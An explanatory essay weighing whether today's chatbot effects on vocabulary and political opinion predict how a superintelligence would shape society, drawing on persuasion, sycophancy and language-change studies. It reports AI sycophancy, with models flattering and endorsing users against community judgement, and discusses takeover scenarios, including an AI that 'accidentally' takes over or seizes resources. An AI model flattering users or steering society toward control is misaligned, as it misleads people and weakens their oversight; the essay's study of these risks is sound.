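# Do the Effects of Today's Language Models on Language and Opinion Predict How a Superintelligence Would Shape Society?

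## What today's effects are and what they are asked to predict

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, and most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Conversations with chatbots measurably affect the words people use and their political opinions. Researchers and AI executives disagree about whether those effects are evidence of how a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, would shape society. As far as the public knows, no such system exists.

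In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six leading language models. Three quarters of them discussed a policy topic, such as tax reform or ranked-choice voting, and the rest chatted about travel. The models were not told to persuade anyone. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of the people who had them said afterwards that the chatbot had changed their views.

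In October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a far larger version of such an effect in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler). He said that most thinking about AI safety concerns either bad people who use AI or an AI that takes over on purpose, but that he found a third case scarier, in which models "accidentally take over the world". In that case, everyone talks to the same model, the model keeps learning from those conversations, and it "just subtly convinces you of something" without any intention. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

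Altman did not base his worry on an experiment. But Hewitt and colleagues measured influence that nobody told the model to exert, so their result is the natural kind of evidence to consider when assessing his worry. Extrapolating from a ten-minute chat to the steering of a whole society requires several further assumptions, any of which could be wrong on its own.

### How a chatbot comes to have tendencies

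Developers make an assistant in two stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training then turns this model into an assistant. In one common method, people compare several answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model to give the higher-rated kind more often. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) traces ChatGPT's distinctive vocabulary to this combination of public text and proprietary fine-tuning, which outsiders cannot inspect.

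Both stages leave tendencies in the model. Here, a disposition is any regular tendency in a model's behaviour, whatever its cause and whether or not the model pursues it as a goal. A stable preference is a disposition to favour one outcome over another across tasks, wordings and situations. For example, a model has a disposition if it speaks warmly of solar power whenever a user asks about climate policy. That disposition would count as a stable preference only if the model also favoured solar when it ranked grant applications or drafted a budget for a user who disliked the idea.

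MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, use "character" to mean a set of stable behavioural dispositions that shape how a system handles ethically significant situations. They include everything added around the model, such as its developer's standing instructions and the filters on its output. By that definition, a developer can change a system's character in an afternoon without retraining anything, which is a reason for caution when projecting a present-day trait decades ahead.

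It matters whether a chatbot influences people by default or because someone instructed it to. *DeliberationBench* measured default influence, which is the effect a chatbot has on people when nobody has told it to persuade them. Instructed persuasion is the effect of a chatbot that someone has prompted or trained to move people towards a given view. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for instance, the researchers told the model which stance on a British political issue to argue for and gave it one of eight persuasion strategies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world-championship debaters and others over 18,978 conversations, and found that the AI systems were reliably more persuasive.

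Results like these show what a system can do when someone tells it which side to argue, but not which side it would take without instructions. Default influence does provide evidence about that, but its effects are smaller. Hewitt and colleagues describe the changes they found as modest compared with those produced by models instructed to persuade.

### How researchers measure influence

People's answers to survey questions change for many reasons unrelated to a chatbot, such as thinking again or reading the scale differently the second time. Researchers therefore randomly assign people either to the conversation under study or to a control group, which has a neutral conversation or none, and compare the two groups. In *DeliberationBench*, the control group chatted with a chatbot about travel. This also helped account for the effect of using a chatbot at all, which might change people's views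 on the half of the twelve topics that concerned how chatbots should behave.

Studies usually measure shifts in opinion in percentage points (pp). If people who talked to the model end with an average agreement of 61 on a 0–100 scale and the control group ends at 53, the shift is 8 pp. Percentage points are easy to confuse with per cent. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 pp, or 41 per cent, further than a fixed message written by AI, so the message must have moved them about 7 pp and the conversation about 10 pp.

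A percentage-point (pp) shift can also describe a change in the share of people who hold a view or do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a rise of over 10 pp in the signing of a real petition, or more than ten extra signatures per hundred people. A 10 pp rise in average agreement can't be converted into a number of people in this way, because everyone might have moved a little without anyone switching from opposition to support. The same experiments showed no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. Prompting the model to supply information about the issue was relatively effective at changing opinions but had no such advantage in getting people to act. Predicting how people will act therefore requires evidence of actual behaviour.

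Individual change is a different quantity again. Hewitt and colleagues report that the average participant's answers moved by 0.94 on a 0–10 scale for questions on American politics and by 1.30 for questions on AI policy. Multiplied by ten, those figures look as large as the effects of instructed persuasion. The comparison is wrong, because the calculation ignores which way each person moved. Write *x* for a person's answer before the conversation and *y* for the answer after it:

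- average individual change = the mean of |*y* − *x*|
- net shift = the mean of (*y* − *x*)

If two people both start at 5 and one moves to 6 while the other moves to 4, their average individual change is 1 but their net shift is 0. Random variation widens this gap, because people seldom give exactly the same number when they answer a question twice. Each random difference adds to the average individual change, while differences in opposite directions cancel in the net shift. The figures of 0.94 and 1.30 compare people with their own earlier answers, not with the control group, so some of that change would have appeared without any conversation about policy.

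Opinions can also spread out while the average stays the same. In *DeliberationBench*, the standard deviation, a measure of how far apart people's answers are, rose by about 0.1 after the policy conversations. The rise was statistically significant in the before-and-after comparison but not in the comparison with the control group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it.

There is no control group for ChatGPT's effect on English, because almost everyone got access to ChatGPT at once. Researchers can build a substitute, called a synthetic control. They take a word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, then look for a weighted mixture of words that it doesn't, whose combined frequency rose and fell with that word's in the years before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the mixture gives an estimate of how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues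 used this method to estimate that the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts rose to about 44 per cent above its expected level, then later fell below that level.

They chose unscripted speech because the words come from the speaker. A "delve" in a written text may have come straight from ChatGPT, in which case the writer's own habits may be unchanged. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also gives this reason.

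### Size, direction and persistence

A prediction can concern the size, direction or persistence of a future AI's influence, and evidence about one of these often provides no information about the others.

Experiments are best at measuring the size of an effect, and the number of users determines how many people an effect of that size reaches. Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that "very small decisions" about a model's behaviour were probably touching hundreds of millions of people, as Fortune (2025) reported. If the share of people holding a view shifts by 1 percentage point across 100 million users, a million people have changed. Applying experimental results in this way assumes that paid participants on an assigned topic resemble users who talk about whatever they like. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* warns that such engagement may be hard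 to get outside a paid survey. The calculation also assumes that the effects of many conversations do not fade or cancel out.

Direction means where people's opinions end up. Hewitt and colleagues compared the net shifts chatbots produced with those from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and talks in small groups. The two sets of shifts were positively correlated, and the six models showed no significant overall differences in their effects. This suggests that chatbots move people roughly where informed discussion would, which is reassuring at face value. But it is a weak forecast, because six models built in similar ways at about the same time may agree for reasons that will not apply to a system built differently. The comparison also covers only American participants and 65 proposals. Still, most of the dispute is about direction,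 because even very strong influence would leave average opinion unchanged if its effects on different people cancelled out.

An effect may persist in a person after the conversation ends, and it may outlast the model that caused it. The declining use of "delve" is a reason not to assume either. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once they recognised it as a mark of AI, and OpenAI's later models used it less.

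### Three ways the present could be evidence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, extrapolates from a current trend in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He starts from "AI psychosis", the delusions that some people develop in long exchanges with chatbots, and from romantic attachments to chatbots. If present models can affect people so strongly, he argues, much more powerful ones that knew a person's daily life and worked on that person for months or years could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most. The argument rests on individual cases, which don't show how fast influence grows as models improve or where it levels off. In Amodei's scenario, an unscrupulous human leader instructs the models to persuade people, so it could come true in full without any AI having aims of its own.

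Today's effects could also help predict a superintelligence's effects if the same mechanism produces both, and in that case the size of today's effect hardly matters. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, describes one such mechanism. ChatGPT can explain how to treat a vulnerable person well, yet it has encouraged users in their delusions. The page attributes this to a gap between understanding which actions are good and being moved to perform them. If that explanation is right, present training methods produce the gap, and developers use similar methods to build a superintelligence, the gap could reappear in that system even if it never drives anyone to psychosis.

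Hackenburg and colleagues found that much of the AI systems' advantage over human experts came from producing more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. A more capable system would presumably keep that advantage, but the finding doesn't show what the system would use it for.

A causal chain can connect today's systems to later ones even if they don't resemble each other. The width of the first railway tracks constrained later trains that had little else in common with the first ones. MacAskill and Davidson describe several such links: people's experience with current assistants forms their expectations of later ones, those expectations affect regulation and what companies build, and each generation of AI helps to develop the next. The chain can break, for example if a company discards its old training data or if competition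 pushes all developers towards the same product whatever they did before.

A finding should change confidence in a forecast only to the extent that the finding is more probable if the forecast is true than if it is false. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio.

### The transition and the society after it

Predictions about "a future with superintelligence" often fail to distinguish the transition, when AI is becoming dominant but people still hold office and control budgets, from the society that results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and that people would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. It calculates that at ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

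An effect may matter in one period and not in the other. A slight bias in an assistant's advice to a head of government could determine a permanent outcome during such a crisis, even if no later system had that bias. Influence over voters matters for as long as votes decide things. Conversely, a drift in language or values that is too slow to matter within a ten-year transition could add up over generations in a society where everyone consults the same few systems.

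MacAskill and Davidson expect most of the impact of AI character to come before superintelligence. They say only that today's choices might also shape the nature of superintelligence itself, and so the world after it.

### Four positions

The disagreement about what today's effects predict comes down to four positions.

- Today's effects are early and weak forms of the steering that a superintelligence would exert.
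- Today's effects come from training artifacts, meaning traits that no one intended and that arise from training data or from the way developers used human ratings, and from users' own choices, so they reveal little about what a later system would do.
- A superintelligence that set out to shape society would do it through power, such as direct control of resources, and findings about conversation therefore concern the wrong channel, or route of influence.
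- Later systems will inherit the influence infrastructure of today's assistants, which is to say their users, the trust people place in them, their stores of personal data and their places in institutions.

Some of these four answers can be true together. The claim about early forms depends on a trend or a shared mechanism, and the claim about artifacts is mainly an objection to the mechanism. The claim about inheritance depends on a causal chain, so it could be true even if every disposition of today's models turned out to be an accident. It is also compatible with the claim about power, because an AI that meant to take control of resources would find it easier if people had already given it access.

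## The case that today's effects are early forms of later steering

The fullest argument that today's effects are early forms of later steering comes from MacAskill and Davidson. They wrote their essay on AI character for Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Their main concern is what companies should build, but the argument also supports a forecast, and researchers who study language and culture have supplied evidence for parts of it. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

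1. Language models have dispositions.
2. A small number of products carry those dispositions to a very large number of people.
3. People absorb some of them.
4. AI systems will take part in more and more decisions, including some of the most important ones.
5. Small differences in disposition will therefore have large effects on society.

Researchers can check the first three premises now, but the fourth is a forecast. Even if all four are true, the conclusion also requires either that small effects add up without fading or cancelling out, or that some of them influence high-stakes decisions.

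### Dispositions

MacAskill and Davidson's definition of character applies to an AI that rigidly follows a fixed set of rules, and to a collection of AIs that works as one. It doesn't require feelings, aims or resemblance to a person, so the first premise is easy to accept.

In the comments on *AI character is a big deal* (2026), a version of the essay on the discussion site LessWrong, one critic argued that "values" or "goals" could replace "character" throughout, leaving the near-trivial claim that how AIs act will matter. One co-author partly agreed, but replied that a word like "goals" implies an AI that pursues outcomes, which they did not want to assume. Still, the breadth of "character" is a problem for forecasting. The term covers both a preference for certain words and a readiness to help a general plan a coup, and nobody has shown that the first helps to predict the second.

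MacAskill gave a more specific example in a 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. An assistant asked about an ethical dilemma might say it is a matter of personal values, decline to advise, set out the arguments people have made, or offer to work through the user's own considerations. He thinks the choice could make a real difference to the views people come away with. He also observed that today's assistants often give all four kinds of answer, depending on the exact question. An assistant that varies this much has tendencies but won't push its users steadily in one direction.

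Some of models' leanings look steadier. Yalda Daryani and colleagues at the University of Southern California reviewed studies of how models perform across cultures. They found that models tend to favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community, according to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*. Even users who write in languages other than English often get American or European examples.

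### Reach through a few providers

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, according to USC Dornsife. Yakura and colleagues argue that the shape of this network matters as well as its size. People ordinarily pick up words from many different people, but chatbot users talk to the same few systems, and every conversation with a given model draws on the same underlying tendencies. Yakura and colleagues compare this to early broadcasting and conclude that a few major providers have the capacity for "latent cultural influence" on a large scale.

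In one simulation, people copy the word choices of those around them and sometimes switch words at random, but one source never switches. When that source is a hub with many connections, its word spreads much further than when the source is at a random place in the network, and it reaches people who have no contact with the hub.

The simulation assumes that people copy, so it isn't evidence that they do. It also assumes that the hub never changes its preference, but the favourite words of OpenAI's models changed within a few versions. It does show why concentration would matter if people absorb a disposition and developers don't change it.

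### From shared wording to shared thinking

In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, participants kept using a chatbot's vocabulary when they no longer had the chatbot, and only 15 of 496 noticed anything unusual about its choice of words. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, expects much more than vocabulary to "rub off", since people will spend a significant part of their time with these systems.

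*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) makes the most developed argument for that broader claim. It argues that a model trained to predict the next piece of text favours common continuations over rare ones, and that its training data contain far more writing from wealthy, English-speaking populations than from others. Post-training on human ratings tends to narrow its style further. When people write and solve problems with the model's help, their work moves towards the model's more probable outputs. That work then shapes expectations about good writing and reasoning, and some of it becomes training data for the next models. The process therefore moves writing and reasoning towards the habits of the groups that wrote most of the data.

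Sourati and colleagues cite evidence for several of these steps:

- Indian participants who used a model to write about topics such as food produced essays that were more like those of American participants, with fewer references to local rituals and symbols.
- People who used ChatGPT to generate ideas produced more of them, in more detail, but the ideas were less varied than those of people working unaided.
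- Writers tended to choose among the continuations a model offered and seldom wrote their own instructions, which suggests that they accepted whatever was good enough.
- People who wrote together with a model that researchers had built to favour one side moved towards that side in a later survey.

The first two findings concern text that people wrote with a model's help, which may be alike simply because the model wrote part of it. A participant who accepts a suggested sentence about a festival may think about the festival exactly as before. The survey comes closer to measuring thought because people gave their own answers, but the model in that study was instructed to favor one side. The survey therefore shows that the model persuaded people on one topic, which is different from narrowing the ways they reason.

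Sourati and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a model showed weaker memory and less coordinated brain activity than those who used other sources. This may be a good reason to worry about learning, but it isn't evidence of convergence, since people can remember less without thinking more alike. In *DeliberationBench*, people's opinions were, if anything, slightly further apart after the ten-minute policy conversations.

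The claim that shared tools narrow thought is plausible but largely untested. Sourati and colleagues note the lack of studies that follow people over time and leave open whether the changes are reversible. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving one group an assistant for a year, taking it away, and then checking whether the group's unaided solutions to new problems are less varied than those of a group that never had one.

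### The decisions AI will take part in

MacAskill and Davidson expect AI systems to advise political leaders and chief executives, draft legislation and run whole organisations. They use the example of Stanislav Petrov to show how much a single disposition can matter. In 1983, Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a satellite alert of American missiles. Protocol required him to report it, but he correctly judged it a false alarm and didn't, which very likely prevented a full retaliatory strike. MacAskill and Davidson also ask what would have happened if AIs had been Mikhail Gorbachev's closest advisers when he refused to hold the Soviet Union together by force.

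They describe four main pathways from character to long-term outcomes:

- Advice: an assistant may look for options that benefit everyone and challenge a reckless plan, or it may flatter the leader who proposed it.
- Concentration of power: a general who is planning a coup may tell an AI to make a new regiment loyal to him alone. One AI follows the instruction, while another refuses and reports him.
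- Ethical reflection: an assistant that a church has set up for its members may help them cut off friends who disagree, or it may help them live by their faith while still presenting other views.
- Conflict: if one country is six months ahead in AI, its rival's leaders may fear that its systems would obey an order to depose them, and may threaten to bomb its data centres. Rules that both sides have negotiated and can verify would reduce that fear.

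These thought experiments show only that character would matter if AI held such positions. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* offers one reason to expect that it will. If AI speeds up technological change, people may need AI advice just to understand what is happening, and those who rely on it most may succeed more often and gain influence. Reliance could then spread among decision-makers even if most people distrusted the advice. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill added that people often have no strong view on how to handle a question and will be content to let the system guide them. He accepts that competition and users' instructions will limit how far companies can choose a system's character.

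For the same piece, a researcher at Forethought wrote out the advice that an AI should ideally give in a range of important future situations, then compared it with the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chatbots often gave a detailed analysis instead of recognising that they lacked the necessary context. They also raised neglected ethical considerations less often than the researcher wanted. The standard was one person's judgement, and nobody measured whether the answers would have changed a decision. Still, unlike counts of the word "delve", the comparison concerns the kind of disposition that the fourth premise is about.

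### How small differences add up

MacAskill and Davidson claim that modest effects could become enormous across hundreds of millions of interactions. Suppose 60 million people vote in a referendum, and 30 million of them have discussed the question with an assistant. If those conversations cause a net shift of 1 percentage point towards "yes" among these users, a net 300,000 people move from "no" to "yes". Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin changes by 600,000 votes, or 1% of all votes cast.

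This assumes that the shift lasts until polling day and that every assistant leans the same way. Suppose instead that an assistant with 70 per cent of the users moves them 1 pp towards "yes", while a rival with the other 30 per cent moves its users 1 pp towards "no". The net shift falls to 0.4 pp, or 120,000 people. If half of that fades before the vote, 60,000 remain and the margin changes by 0.2 pp. If referendum margins are spread evenly between a 20-point defeat and a 20-point victory, that change would reverse about one result in 200, compared with about one in 40 for the full effect.

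Influence can cancel out in other ways. An assistant that agrees with what each user already thinks may push users' opinions further apart without changing the average. An assistant may also replace a newspaper or a friend who would have moved the same voter just as far. Opponents may also notice an assistant's political lean and campaign against it.

Over many years, persistence matters even more. Let *s* be the new shift that conversations cause each year, and *r* the share of the existing shift that survives from one year to the next. If both stay constant and *r* is below 1, the accumulated shift approaches:

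- long-run shift = *s* / (1 − *r*)

With *s* at 1 pp and *r* at 0.5, the total levels off at 2 pp however long the conversations continue. With *r* at 0.9 it approaches 10 pp, and if nothing fades it keeps growing until everyone is persuaded. An experiment that measures opinions only once, straight after a conversation, can estimate *s* but not *r*. A 1 pp shift measured today could therefore be half of the eventual total or the start of a very large change.

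Rare, high-stakes decisions don't depend on this arithmetic. Petrov happened to be on duty, and another officer might have reported the alert. If copies of one model held every such post, they would probably all make the same judgement, so a single disposition could decide the outcome without changing average opinion. Measuring opinion shifts does little to predict such cases. Testing models in simulated crises would be more relevant, provided they behaved the same way in real ones.

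### From the transition to superintelligence

In the LessWrong discussion of *AI character is a big deal*, a co-author expected most of the impact of AI character to come before superintelligence. They argued that a superintelligence's character is hard to affect directly because later work by slightly superhuman AIs will override today's. They expected a mostly indirect effect, with AI character during the transition influencing which countries, companies and people are in charge when superintelligence arrives, and what institutions surround it.

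Today's choices would have a direct effect later only if they set a lasting precedent. An AI's constitution is the document in which its developer describes how it should behave. MacAskill and Davidson write that if today's choices did set such a precedent, drafting a constitution would be "like writing instructions to god".

Michael Dickens, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI character is a big deal*, accepted that character matters in the transition but doubted that present methods of instilling it would work on a superintelligence. He argued that a superintelligence would completely control the long-term future, so basically the only thing that matters beforehand is how people build it. Davidson replied that the transition would affect how people build it, much as people's behaviour over the past two decades has shaped today's AI. He conceded that work on character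 would be pointless if alignment, the problem of giving an AI the aims its developers intend, proved hopeless.

Another critic, in the LessWrong thread on *AI character is a big deal*, argued that constitutions are unimportant for predicting what a superintelligence would be like, even if developers train it with similar methods. The critic thought a model's behaviour comes mostly from training that rewards it for completing increasingly complex tasks. The critic offered no measurements, and neither did a commenter who replied that developers probably derive some of those rewards from the constitution, and that a character which is stable before such training might survive it or even become more firmly fixed.

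The essay therefore makes a good case that the dispositions of AI systems will matter during the transition, if people let those systems make important decisions. Its case that a superintelligence would steer society in the ways chatbots influence people now is much weaker, because it also requires dispositions to carry over from today's models to a very different system. Even the plan of choosing a good character depends on a predictable link between the character developers aim for and the one they get, as one of the essay's two writers acknowledged on LessWrong. The vocabulary findings count against such a link. They are the clearest case of people absorbing a model's disposition, and nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted its models to favour "delve".

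## The case that today's effects come from training artifacts and user choices

The spread of "delve" was probably an accident. A sceptic can say the same of most of the effects chatbots now have on people, and conclude that these effects reveal little about where a superintelligence would take society. This position usually combines three claims:

- The model did not aim at the effect, which is a training artifact.
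- Users produced the effect by choosing when to use the tool and what to use it for.
- Competition between companies and instructions from people will remove the trait behind the effect, or replace it with another.

Each claim can be true without the others. "Delve" fits the first claim, and also the third, since later models used the word less, but users hardly chose it. A student who asks for the best case for rent control and finds it convincing did choose the direction of the effect, but competition is unlikely to make chatbots unwilling to write that case, because customers want it.

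The claims also affect different parts of a forecast. A model without an aim won't try another way to influence people when one fails, although its influence may still be large. User choice affects the direction of that influence, because people who want different things will steer the same model in different directions. Outside pressure affects how long the influence lasts, since even a strong tendency can't build up over decades if companies train it away within a year.

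### What people use chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyses a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. A language model classified one message from each, without any researcher reading them. Nearly 80 per cent of use was for practical guidance, information or writing. Only 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent were games and role play. About two thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise, translate or otherwise rework text that the user had supplied. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that the same three uses still led in 2026, although making and analysing images and other media had grown to 7.8 per cent of messages.

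These figures support part of the claim about user choice. Someone who pastes in a complaint letter to a landlord has already decided to complain, and the chatbot mostly affects how the letter reads. The long, intimate exchanges that worry Amodei are a small part of ChatGPT use.

Even 1.9 per cent is a large number of messages, roughly 50 million a day, because ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. The sample also excluded minors, logged-out users and people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, and most of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

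People who ask a model for advice choose the question, but the model selects which considerations to mention. Chatterji and colleagues classed 49 per cent of messages as "asking", in which the user wants information or advice for a decision, 40 per cent as "doing", in which the user wants a piece of work, and 11 per cent as expressing a view or feeling. In an example from MacAskill and Davidson, someone asks an AI how to vote. Because this person has only weak views, the model's own tendencies could decide which kind of answer they get.

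### Why agreement need not move society one way

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) reports it in fairly simple chatbots. The researchers gave five of them 333 opinions adapted from tweets about abortion, feminism, atheism and climate change, 199 in favour and 134 against. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed.

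*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 later models with people. When asked for personal advice, the models endorsed users' actions 47 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of them.

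A model that agrees with everyone has a strong disposition, but that disposition has no political direction of its own. Suppose a share *p* of users support a policy and the rest oppose it. Let *a* be the distance that agreement pushes each user towards the side they already favour, and *b* the distance that the model's own lean pushes everyone towards the policy. Supporters then move by *b* + *a* and opponents by *b* − *a*, which gives:

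- net shift = *b* + *a*(2*p* − 1)
- change in the gap between the two sides = 2*a*

Suppose the public is evenly divided, with agreement (*a*) at 5 pp and the lean (*b*) at 1 pp. Supporters move up 6 pp and opponents move down 4 pp, so the gap between them widens by 10 pp. Average opinion rises by only 1 pp, all of it from the lean, because the effects of agreement on the two sides cancel out.

If 60 per cent of users support a position, agreement does contribute to the average, and the net shift rises to 2 percentage points. Sycophancy therefore helps whichever side already has more users. That could make a society harder to change, but would not move it towards an outcome the model preferred.

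Such effects cancel out only on questions where people take opposite sides. In an experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who had the sycophantic one rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. If both parties to a quarrel consult such a chatbot, its effects on who they think was right may cancel out, but both become less willing to apologise. Society could therefore see fewer reconciliations, even though the model favoured neither party.

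### Agreeable chatbots that bring people closer together

The calculation assumes that agreement pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Each participant faced ten of the decisions and first said which way they leaned on each. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned the participant to no chat, a chat with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted two and a half to four minutes.

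The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. But people who had leaned towards a higher answer ended 0.11 standard deviations lower than similar people who had no chat, and those who had leaned towards a lower answer ended 0.10 higher. The gap between the two groups was 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, smaller than it was without a chat, so *a* in the notation above was negative.

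Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82 per cent of them predicted that the chats would widen the gap. Instead it shrank, probably because the assistant, while mostly agreeing, also mentioned things the user had neglected. On problems with a correct answer, people's errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic assistant, supporting considerations rose to 77 per cent and the gap no longer shrank measurably. So agreement does strengthen people's leanings, but in ordinary use the information the assistant added had a larger effect.

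This doesn't contradict the results on personal conflicts. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of chatbot, so their experiment can't show whether people would have been more willing to apologise if they hadn't talked to a chatbot at all. The decisions also differ, because few people's pride depends much on a tax estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity or self-image is at stake.

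Others think ordinary chatbots do narrow opinion. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of research on chatbots, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue that a single authoritative voice entrenches users' existing beliefs and also makes their values less diverse. These effects work against each other, since entrenched disagreement preserves variety. Both could still occur, for example if a chatbot confirms the opinions people already hold and supplies a standard one where they have none. The review offers no new measurements of how often either happens.

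Ghosh and colleagues blame design choices made to keep users engaged, rather than anything inherent in language models, and propose showing users several contrasting characters at once. Their diagnosis gives sceptics some support, because a forecast based on today's interface would fail if companies changed that interface.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment on American politics in which researchers presented a chatbot as a supporter of either the participant's party or the other one, and had it either agree or disagree with the participant on an issue the participant had picked. Conversations reduced hostility between the parties when the chatbot defied partisan expectations, for example by agreeing with the participant while presented as a supporter of the other party. Whoever configures a chatbot can therefore affect whether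 it reduces political hostility, even if the underlying model stays the same.

### Competition and human instruction

MacAskill and Davidson say the core counterargument to their own case is that companies compete for customers, public approval and power, which may leave room for only a narrow range of AI characters, such as assistants that help with nearly everything and perhaps flatter their users. Or companies may let customers adjust an assistant's character, in which case it will reflect the customer.

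Human instructions then limit how much any remaining character can affect events. If people can check a task's answer, the AI can do little but give it or refuse. Users who want something unethical can ignore the AI's objections, divide the job into harmless-looking parts, or retrain the model. The counterargument also applies to a company that AI runs almost entirely. An AI adviser might nudge its human leaders to spend more computing power on alignment research, but they would make the decision, and market forces and their own priorities would matter more. They could steer the company without checking most of the AI's work, just as chief executives now steer large firms without reading every memo.

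Their main reply is that these constraints are loose. Companies with very different cultures succeed in the same market, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already behave differently. During a rapid transition, the leading company might have no close competitor, or there might be too little time for it to lose ground over a choice that costs a little profit. The public also cares intensely about some kinds of AI behaviour and hardly at all about others, such as what an AI says about the foundations of ethics.

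They add that some changes would cost a company almost nothing but matter enormously in rare cases. Constitutional crises seldom happen, so customers don't choose an assistant for how it would behave in one. A company could therefore decide, without losing sales, how its model should respond to an order that might be illegal.

This is a good reply to the claim that character won't matter, but it doesn't make character easier to predict. If sales don't shape how a model acts in a constitutional crisis, its conduct will come from deliberate design or from whatever ordinary training happened to leave behind, and in the second case an artifact could decide the outcome. Commercial pressure to remove artifacts is therefore weakest in some of the situations where they could do the most damage, and ordinary conversations are poor evidence of how a model would act in those situations.

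Studies of sycophancy partly test how competition affects a trait. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight preference for the less sycophantic assistant. The more sycophantic one scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale, and people were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

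The two results are consistent if users like roughly the amount of agreement they now get. Cheng and colleagues compared a commercial level of sycophancy with a much lower one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a commercial level with a much higher one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and the share of supporting ones had not risen significantly since 2024. Competition seems to be keeping sycophancy near its current level, which is evidence against both the sceptic's claim that outside pressure will remove it and the fear that it will keep growing.

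### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are among the sceptics who reject the question of what a model aims at. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare the models to markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which they call social technologies, or systematic ways of reorganising relationships among people. On this view, a chatbot user seems to be dealing with a machine but is in an indirect relationship with the many people who wrote the model's training text. An earlier *Science* article by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), described such models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated.

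Their main concept is the coarse-graining, a simplified representation that keeps some features of a complex thing and discards the rest. Prices and census categories are examples. Large societies can't work without such simplifications, but the loss of information may benefit one group at another's expense. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let merchants trade grain without inspecting every load. They also let the owners of grain elevators mix just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the whole lot at the higher grade. Farmers believed they were being robbed but struggled to explain how.

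The grading system had no goals of its own, yet it moved money from farmers to grain elevator owners. Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to have similar effects. A model that summarises public comments for a government agency will pick out common themes well but tend to miss the unusual comment that reports a new problem. Officials who rely on the summary may hear less from people whose circumstances are rare, even though nobody intended to silence them.

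People will also adapt to the technology and fight over it. If senior officials in China judge their subordinates by reports that a language model writes, the subordinates can try to doctor the documents the model draws on. Who gains will depend on details that nobody can work out in advance, so Farrell and Shalizi decline to make strong predictions. Their one "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using language models will be less controllable than critics fear and supporters hope.

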